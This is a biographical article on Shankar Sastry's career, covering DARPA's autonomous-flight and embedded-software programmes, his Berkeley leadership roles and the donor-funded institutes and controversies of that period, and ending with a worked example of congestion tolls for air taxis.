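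Keviczky and Balas, in *Flight Test of a Receding Horizon Controller for Autonomous UAV Guidance*, describe one of the controllers in detail. It ran on an ordinary laptop on board. Every half second, it predicted the aircraft's path over the next 40 half-second steps and chose changes in speed, turn rate and climb rate to minimise

J = sum over 40 steps of (weighted position error)² + (weighted change in commands)².

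It applied that choice, measured the new position and solved the problem again. The first term kept the aircraft on its route, and the second discouraged abrupt commands. With the weights they chose, an error in altitude counted as much as a horizontal error ten times as large.

At the design speed of about 154 metres a second, the controller planned about 3 kilometres ahead. Its turn rate was limited to 0.035 radians a second, so a full circle at that limit would have taken three minutes and had a radius of about 4.4 kilometres. That is gentle compared with the "extreme maneuvers" in Sastry's briefing. Keviczky and Balas also left limits on vertical acceleration and bank angle out of the flight code and tested them only in simulation. The flight therefore showed that a computer could solve this kind of problem repeatedly in the air, but it didn't test the whole design at the aircraft's limits.

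Other parts of the programme used helicopters. *Rotary wing final experiments for the software enabled control program* (Johnson, Schrage and Vachtsevanos, 2005) describes flights at Fort Benning, Georgia, on August 25, 2004, that tested adaptive controllers and control after faults. On May 26, 2005, SEC software took control of a larger unmanned helicopter, the Renegade (Boeing, 2005). In the last demonstration, on February 23, 2006, the Renegade planned routes around known and newly appearing threats, flew close to the ground and used camera images to find safe landing places, according to Boeing (2006). MIT News described SEC as a five-year effort, but more than seven years passed between the 1998 contracts and the 2006 flight.

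SEC delivered the shared platform and the flights. The evidence that anyone adopted the results is weaker, because it comes from the contractor, Boeing. In Boeing's 2004 announcement, Bay, by then the programme manager, said the technology was moving to J-UCAS, DARPA's unmanned combat aircraft programme. The Defense Department ended J-UCAS in 2006. Boeing's announcement that year mentions two unmanned helicopters, the A160 and the Maverick. It calls the technology "very cost-effective" but gives no figures, although cheaper flight software had been one of Fernandez's main aims.

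### The Expeditions and BioSpice

Five university projects, the Expeditions, were to explore a world in which computers are everywhere and people barely notice them:

- At Berkeley, Endeavour planned a worldwide data store that would encrypt and copy its contents automatically, along with operating systems for very small devices.
- Carnegie Mellon's Aura would move a person's work from one nearby computer to another. Its researchers reported that the energy needed for the same task could vary more than ten-thousandfold with the interface, the form of the data and the choice between computing and transmitting.
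- MIT had Project Oxygen.
- The University of Washington's Portolano/Workscape included a command post that soldiers could set up quickly in an old building, and a laboratory that recorded its own experiments.
- Infosphere, at Georgia Tech and the Oregon Graduate Institute, would filter large flows of information for each user.

ITO moved into biology with BioSpice. Genes switch one another on and off through the proteins they produce, so engineers can model them somewhat like a circuit. ITO planned to extend an existing program, Bio/Spice, to the cell cycle of the bacterium *Caulobacter*. It divides into two different kinds of cell, partly because some proteins gather at one end before it splits. A model that treats the cell as evenly mixed can't represent that, so the new version would have several compartments and track where proteins were. In the longer term, Sastry hoped to build devices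 that process information inside cells.

### Which programmes were new

Fernandez reported fiscal 1999 results for several other ITO programmes, including Active Networks, Next Generation Internet, Communicator and Quorum, which managed shared computing resources on warships. Fiscal 1999 ended in September 1999, so Sastry almost certainly inherited these as well.

A second group of programmes is harder to assign. Fernandez gave fiscal 2000 as the first year for those on energy-saving computers, translation, sensor networks, ubiquitous computing and two kinds of robot software. But five university agreements in one of the robot programmes, Mobile Autonomous Robot Software, have consecutive numbers from fiscal 1999, as do several agreements for sensor networks. Even programmes that did begin in fiscal 2000 had probably taken shape before Sastry arrived, because the government sends its budget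 request to Congress about eight months before the fiscal year starts.

The programmes most likely to have begun under Sastry are Program Composition for Embedded Systems and Web-in-a-Box, which was to give ships and remote posts a local copy of the online information they needed. Fernandez gave fiscal 2001 as the first year for both, although Program Composition had already made small awards in fiscal 2000, including $100,000 to Stanford. Model-Based Integration of Embedded Software probably began under Sastry too, because its main contracts have fiscal 2000 numbers. The dates don't show whose ideas these programmes were, and Sastry didn't name the managers behind them in his briefing.

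### Why testing was not enough

By the time Sastry returned to the advisory committee on May 10, 2001, he had left the directorship and was chairing his department at Berkeley. He spoke with Gill and Gary Koob, who led a group that coordinated federal research on software whose failure could be dangerous. *High Confidence Software & Systems Report to PITAC* (Sastry, Gill and Koob, 2001) summarised five workshops held during 2000. Two covered aviation, and the others covered network security, hybrid and embedded systems, and medical devices.

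The June aviation workshop, which DARPA hosted, concluded that verification by testing cost too much and discouraged the adoption of new or modified technology. Software with 30 independent on/off settings has about a billion combinations, which a machine running a thousand tests a second could check in 12 days. With 50 settings, it would need more than 35,000 years. Engineers therefore test a small sample, and after a change they may have to repeat much of the work. The workshop recommended that DARPA's management consider a new programme with a demanding aviation problem as its test case.

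Participants in the medical workshop, held at the Walter Reed Army Institute of Research in November, found that no organisation was coordinating research on reliable software for medical devices. They estimated that the Food and Drug Administration, which helped to organise the workshop, had about five software certification staff, who could only advise on good practice. They expected advances in biology to bring many more devices for approval.

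Sastry and his colleagues wanted evidence of safety to come from the way engineers built the software, for example through programming languages that carry proofs and tools that generate correct code from a design. Testing would remain as a check on the result.

### The office that replaced ITO

By 2002 DARPA had replaced ITO with the Information Processing Technology Office (IPTO), reviving the name of the office through which it had funded computing from 1962. DARPA also applied the new name to old records. One version of its fiscal 2000 contract list puts a $50,000 payment to the research organisation MITRE for SEC under ITO, and a fuller version puts it under IPTO.

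The focus also changed under Ronald Brachman, an artificial intelligence researcher who became IPTO's director in 2002. He concentrated on "cognitive systems", computers that could reason, learn from experience and explain what they were doing. One of the new office's main programmes, Personalized Assistant that Learns, funded software assistants for office workers and military commanders.

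## Leading Berkeley engineering, and present work

Sastry ran a research laboratory at Berkeley before he went to DARPA, and the EECS department after he came back. There is little public record of his work in either job. There is more about his later posts at CITRIS and as dean of engineering, partly because donors paid for buildings and institutes.

### The laboratory and the department

Sastry directed the Electronics Research Laboratory from 1996 to 1999. According to the American Automatic Control Council, the laboratory covered computer science and every branch of electrical engineering. It was an "organized research unit", the University of California's term for a body that supports research outside the teaching departments. The director of such a unit manages grants, shared staff and space, while the professors choose their own problems and supervise their own students, so it is hard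 to credit the director with any particular result.

As EECS chair from January 2001 to June 2004, Sastry had more say over personnel. A department chair assigns teaching, manages a budget and proposes hires and promotions, which faculty committees and campus administrators then review. The biography in the Computer History Museum's *Shankar Sastry* gives the dates of his term but lists no hires, courses or reforms from it.

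### CITRIS and TRUST

CITRIS belongs to the Berkeley, Davis, Merced and Santa Cruz campuses. Professors answer to their own departments, so the CITRIS director can't order them to work together but can offer them money and space.

At CITRIS, Sastry offered seed funding, small grants that let groups start projects before they could win larger ones. Paul Wright, a mechanical engineer, succeeded him as acting director. In *August ’07 Newsletter*, Wright (2007) called the seed-funded projects a major accomplishment and expected them to grow into new centres. He also thanked Sastry for focusing the research on five areas: healthcare, services, intelligent infrastructure, developing regions, and energy and the environment. Wright was writing a farewell to a "good friend", so his praise is weak evidence, but CITRIS still has a seed-funding programme. His thanks covered "the past two years", which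 fits a start at CITRIS in 2005 better than one in 2004.

Wright had joined the leadership under Sastry as chief scientist for the Berkeley campus, and Alex Pang took the same post for Santa Cruz. CITRIS was then planning a headquarters at Berkeley, with laboratories for visitors from industry and the other three campuses. Wright wanted the building to be an experiment in saving energy. CITRIS expected to open it in the summer of 2008, a year after Sastry left.

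During the same period, Sastry directed the Team for Research in Ubiquitous Secure Technology (TRUST). The National Science Foundation funded it as one of its Science and Technology Centers, which receive long grants to work on problems too large for a single research group. CITRIS's profile of Sastry credits him with helping to establish TRUST and connects it with his concern for cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure.

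Computer security matters to control engineers because a feedback controller acts on its sensor readings even when an attacker has falsified them. Suppose a driver sets the cruise control to 100 kilometres an hour, and an attacker makes the speed sensor read 10 too low. At a true speed of 100 the sensor reads 90, so the controller opens the throttle until the reading reaches 100 and the car is going 110. A proof that the controller always reaches the chosen speed would not prevent this, because the proof assumes the sensor is accurate.

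### What a dean can do

Sastry became dean in July 2007. According to *Dean, College of Engineering* (2025), a recruiting profile by the executive search firm WittKieffer, the dean reports to the provost and is responsible for academic programmes, personnel, budgets, fundraising and relations with alumni and industry. By 2025 the college had about 4,200 undergraduates, 2,500 graduate students and nearly 250 faculty. Sastry oversaw the whole EECS department, which the dean now shares with a newer college of computing.

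The Jacobs Institute for Design Innovation is the largest addition of Sastry's deanship with a well-documented budget. The Jacobs Foundation gave $20 million for it in June 2013. Paul Jacobs, an alumnus and then chief executive of the chip company Qualcomm, sat on the college's advisory board.

Students helped win the gift. University Innovation Fellows' *Berkeley Students Help Land $20MM From Jacobs Foundation for Design Institute* describes how two of them, Jared Karp and Adam Eastman, tried to attract money and industry partners for student design work. In May 2013, student project teams presented to the advisory board, including Jacobs, and the gift came a month later. Donors rarely decide on a gift that large in a month, so the students probably strengthened a case the college was already making.

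The institute needed a building, and the University of California's *Soda Hall Expansion* sets out the plan for one next to the computer science building:

| Item | Plan for 2013–14 |
|---|---|
| Total floor area | 24,000 square feet |
| Usable area, without corridors, stairs and the like | 18,000 square feet |
| Gifts in hand | $2.0 million |
| Gifts pledged | $18.0 million |
| Gifts still to find | $3.7 million |
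| Total budget | $23.7 million |

That comes to nearly $1,000 per square foot, all from gifts. The money in hand and pledged totals exactly $20 million, which suggests the university meant to spend the whole Jacobs gift on the building and pay for teaching and staff from other sources.

Jacobs Hall has workshops where students make prototypes and work in teams. At the opening, Jacobs said he wanted to "change the way that engineering education is done", according to LMS Architects' *UC Berkeley Jacobs Institute for Design Innovation*. The architects also say their design target was to cut energy use by 90%. The building eased the college's shortage of space only slightly. Its usable area is less than three square feet per student, based on the 2025 student body, and WittKieffer still counted laboratories, classrooms and earthquake safety among the next dean's problems.

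The Fung Institute for Engineering Leadership, named after the alumnus and donor Coleman Fung, also dates from Sastry's deanship. It helps run the Master of Engineering, a professional degree for people who plan to work in industry instead of research. According to UC Berkeley's guidance for the degree, students must pass both the technical and leadership parts of an examination to graduate, and the institute gives the leadership part orally.

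In 2011, the college appointed Oscar Dubon as associate dean for equity and inclusion, to bring in more students and faculty from underrepresented groups. California had barred its public universities from considering race or sex in admissions since the 1990s, so Dubon's first task was to raise the "yield", the share of admitted students who enrol. The college could do this without changing whom it admitted. For graduate students, Sastry said in *Equity and access at UC Berkeley* (2011), "fellowship support is the primary factor in improving yield". He said that winning over high school students was more complicated.

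Tsu-Jae King Liu, an electrical engineer, succeeded Sastry as dean in 2018. She was the first woman to hold the post, as CITRIS's *Tsu-Jae King Liu named new dean of Berkeley Engineering* notes.

### The Blum Center and development engineering

Sastry also directed the Blum Center for Developing Economies from 2007 to 2022, according to the author biography in Su, Mehr and Sastry's *Congestion Games with Heterogeneous Valuations* (2026). In 2006, before Sastry became director, Richard Blum, a San Francisco financier and University of California regent, gave $15 million for a centre on global poverty, and Inside Bay Area (2006) reported that its courses would begin that autumn.

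Under Sastry, the centre promoted a subject called development engineering. He explained it in a series of columns collected in the Blum Center's *Cruelest Month, COVID-19, and Fiat Lux*. Development economists had learned to use randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets help first, to test ways of reducing poverty. Development engineers would take the methods that worked and adapt, enlarge or reinvent them for other places.

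Sastry's best example was Elizabeth Hausler, a Berkeley-trained engineer whose organisation, Build Change, helps people build houses that survive earthquakes. Besides the seismic engineering, her organisation had to win over communities and governments, find loans for homeowners and train builders, and Hausler told the centre that the engineering was not the hardest part. This supports Sastry's case for teaching engineers about finance and policy, but it also means that better technology alone may achieve little. There is also a gap between the two halves of his definition, because a trial tests one version of a programme in one place, and an engineer who reinvents the programme for somewhere else needs a new trial.

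By late 2019, one development engineering course had 44 students, more than half of them from outside the United States. The centre planned to hire two professors, one jointly with an engineering department and the other with the business school. Joint posts help a new field last, because a centre usually depends on professors whose careers are based elsewhere.

When COVID-19 arrived, Sastry reported on what people around the centre were doing. Dan Fletcher's group was adapting a mobile-phone microscope to read a rapid test. Paige Balcom, a graduate student in Uganda, was using her plastics business to make face shields for doctors. Sastry co-directed the C3.ai Digital Transformation Institute, an artificial intelligence research consortium, which chose the spread of the virus as its first subject.

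### The institute in Shenzhen

In 2014, in the middle of Sastry's deanship, Berkeley formed a joint institute with Tsinghua University and the government of Shenzhen, in southern China. It has drawn more criticism than anything else the university began in those years.

In 2023, the Daily Beast reported that the Chinese government and Tsinghua had invested $240 million in the Tsinghua-Berkeley Shenzhen Institute between 2014 and 2018, and that Berkeley had not formally disclosed the investment to the US government. US universities must report large foreign gifts and contracts to the Department of Education. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *UC Berkeley Failed To Disclose $220 Million Deal* summarised the findings. Its $220 million figure is probably lower because it leaves out Tsinghua's share.

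The Republican heads of two House committees opened an inquiry that July (Times Higher Education, *US lawmakers probe Tsinghua-Berkeley research institute*, 2023). The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2023) said the institute gave China easy access to Berkeley's research, which China could use for military advantage. The lawmakers' letter to the university cited the institute's own web pages, including one about a project with China's National University of Defense Technology and another about a prize in a chip design contest, as the committee's published notes show. In *UC Berkeley Collaborating with The CCP Through Partnership with Tsinghua University* (2023), the committee's chairman added that companies on a US trade blacklist sat on the institute's advisory board.

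Berkeley replied that its researchers did only work they could publish openly, and in 2024 it decided to give up its ownership of the institute. The Trump administration later opened its own investigation into the undisclosed money, including $220 million from the Chinese side, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *UC Berkeley Received Six-Figure Donations From CCP Officials, Records Show*.

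The House letter went to the university's president, Michael Drake, and Berkeley's chancellor, Carol Christ. Sastry was dean when the institute began, but that does not show what part, if any, his office had in its funding or in Berkeley's decisions about disclosure.

### How Sastry thinks engineers should learn

Jacobs Hall and the Blum Center fit what Sastry told Galloni in the 1993 Harvard interview, that engineering was "a more collective endeavor" and that he tried to pair theory with practical applications.

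As dean, he taught no undergraduates for 11 years. In autumn 2019 he returned with a robotics course for 200 of them, and wrote in a Blum Center column that he would have to add a lot to his own textbook, by then more than 20 years old. He recorded every lecture, so students could pause at a difficult proof or, if they already knew the subject, watch at one and a half times the speed. Sastry expected this to free teachers for harder questions, so that professors would become guides instead of "holders of knowledge". His argument depends on students watching the recordings and coming with questions, but a student who falls behind can put off a recording more easily than a lecture.

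He made a broader version of the case in November 2022, when he became founding chancellor of Plaksha, a new technical university in northern India that depends on philanthropy. He said in a statement from Plaksha University (2022) that higher education was "at an inflection point". He wanted to combine technology, entrepreneurship and design, and to have students work on the "messy" problems of whole societies. He had chaired the university's academic advisory board for the previous five years.

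The chancellorship is honorary and unpaid. In Indian universities, the vice-chancellor normally runs daily affairs and the chancellor is a figurehead, so Sastry has much less direct control at Plaksha than he had as dean. The advisory board may have given him more influence than the chancellorship over what students learn there.

### Present posts

Sastry is still a professor at Berkeley, with appointments in EECS, bioengineering and mechanical engineering, and holds an endowed chair in computer science named after the software entrepreneur Thomas Siebel. Su and colleagues credit him with about 750 technical papers and more than 75 doctoral students.

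He is also faculty director of two centres. One, the FHL Vive Center for Enhanced Reality, mixes computer-generated scenes with real ones for use in self-driving machines, the performing arts and education. Its projects include Robot Open Autonomous Racing, a driverless racing programme that works with the German simulation company BeamNG.

The other is the Technology Competitiveness and Industrial Policy Center. Mark Liu, former executive chairman of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, founded and funds it. Liu argues that globalisation has separated American research from manufacturing, so inventions made in the United States often create wealth elsewhere. The centre opened in February 2025, a few weeks after the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised the AI industry with a cheap and capable model. In Business Wire's *New UC Berkeley Center to Address American Competitiveness in Advanced Technology*,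 Sastry said this made it "increasingly imperative to restore U.S. leadership in advanced technology", including AI.

"Restore" fits manufacturing better than AI, since American companies had the leading AI models then and still do. The centre's first studies are mostly about manufacturing. After an initial study on batteries, it chose five more in July 2025, on electric vehicles, nuclear power, nuclear fusion, chip manufacturing and semiconductors for high-power equipment, according to Business Wire's *Technology Competitiveness and Industrial Policy Center Announces Policy Study Awards*. None is specifically about AI models. Sastry said the studies would help plan the "hyperstructure" that new technologies need to spread.

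The centre promises policymakers independent advice. Its founder ran the world's largest chipmaker, which is relevant to its semiconductor studies, although academics at MIT and Stanford lead them.

### Tolls for crowded skies

Sastry's current research uses economics directly. With Pan-Yang Su, a doctoral student, and Negar Mehr, a Berkeley mechanical engineer, he studies travellers who choose where to go and slow one another down on the way. One application is air taxis, which would share routes and landing sites. Having worked in the 1990s on how two aircraft could pass safely, he now studies how many should fly and who should be on board.

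The simplest useful example in the paper has one route. If a fraction x of the population travels, each traveller suffers a delay worth x. The values people place on the trip are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and anyone who stays home gets 0.

1. Left alone, people travel if the trip is worth more to them than the delay. When x travel, they are the x who value it most, and the last of them values it at 1 − x. Traffic settles where 1 − x = x, so half the population travels.
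2. Each extra traveller also delays everyone else. The delay rises by one unit for each unit of traffic and falls on x people, so the harm to others is x. Nobody counts that harm when deciding.
3. A toll equal to x makes them count it. The full cost of a trip becomes 2x, and traffic settles where 1 − x = 2x, at one third.

Total welfare is the value of the trips minus the delay, or x − x²/2 − x². It is largest at x = 1/3, so the toll gives the best possible result. The toll doesn't count as a loss because it only moves money from travellers to whoever collects it.

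| | No toll | Toll equal to traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Share who travel | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Delay for each traveller | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Toll for each traveller | 0 | 1/3 |
| Travellers' total gain, after delay and toll | 1/8 | 1/18 |
| Toll revenue | 0 | 1/9 |
| Total welfare | 1/8 | 1/6 |

The toll raises welfare by a third but cuts the travellers' own gain by more than half. Everyone who travelled before the toll is worse off until the city spends the revenue on them. Sharing the revenue equally among the whole population would still leave the keenest travellers slightly worse off than before. Whether a city should adopt such a toll depends partly on how it uses the money.

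Economists have long known this result. Su and colleagues extend it to travellers who choose among several destinations and value each one differently. A single cutoff separates those who go from those who don't when there is one destination, but with two, no single ranking puts everyone in order because some people prefer the first and some the second. The paper proves that a short list of thresholds still describes the outcome. In one example with nine units of travellers, people choosing for themselves go to the first destination only if they value it at least 2 more than the second, and half a unit goes there. The best threshold is 1, which sends two units there and cuts total delay from 307 to 286.

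Air taxis also face a hard limit, because a landing site has only so many slots. Suppose everyone values the trip at between 2 and 3, the delay still equals the traffic, and only half the population fits. Without a price, no stable outcome exists, because everyone left out wants to travel and each person is too small a part of the traffic to break the limit alone. A toll of 1/2 and a capacity fee of 3/2 solve this. With the delay of 1/2, they add up to 2.5, so exactly the half who value the trip most will fly. An operator can calculate the toll from the traffic and how delay grows with it. The capacity fee also depends on how much people value the trip, which the operator would have to find out.
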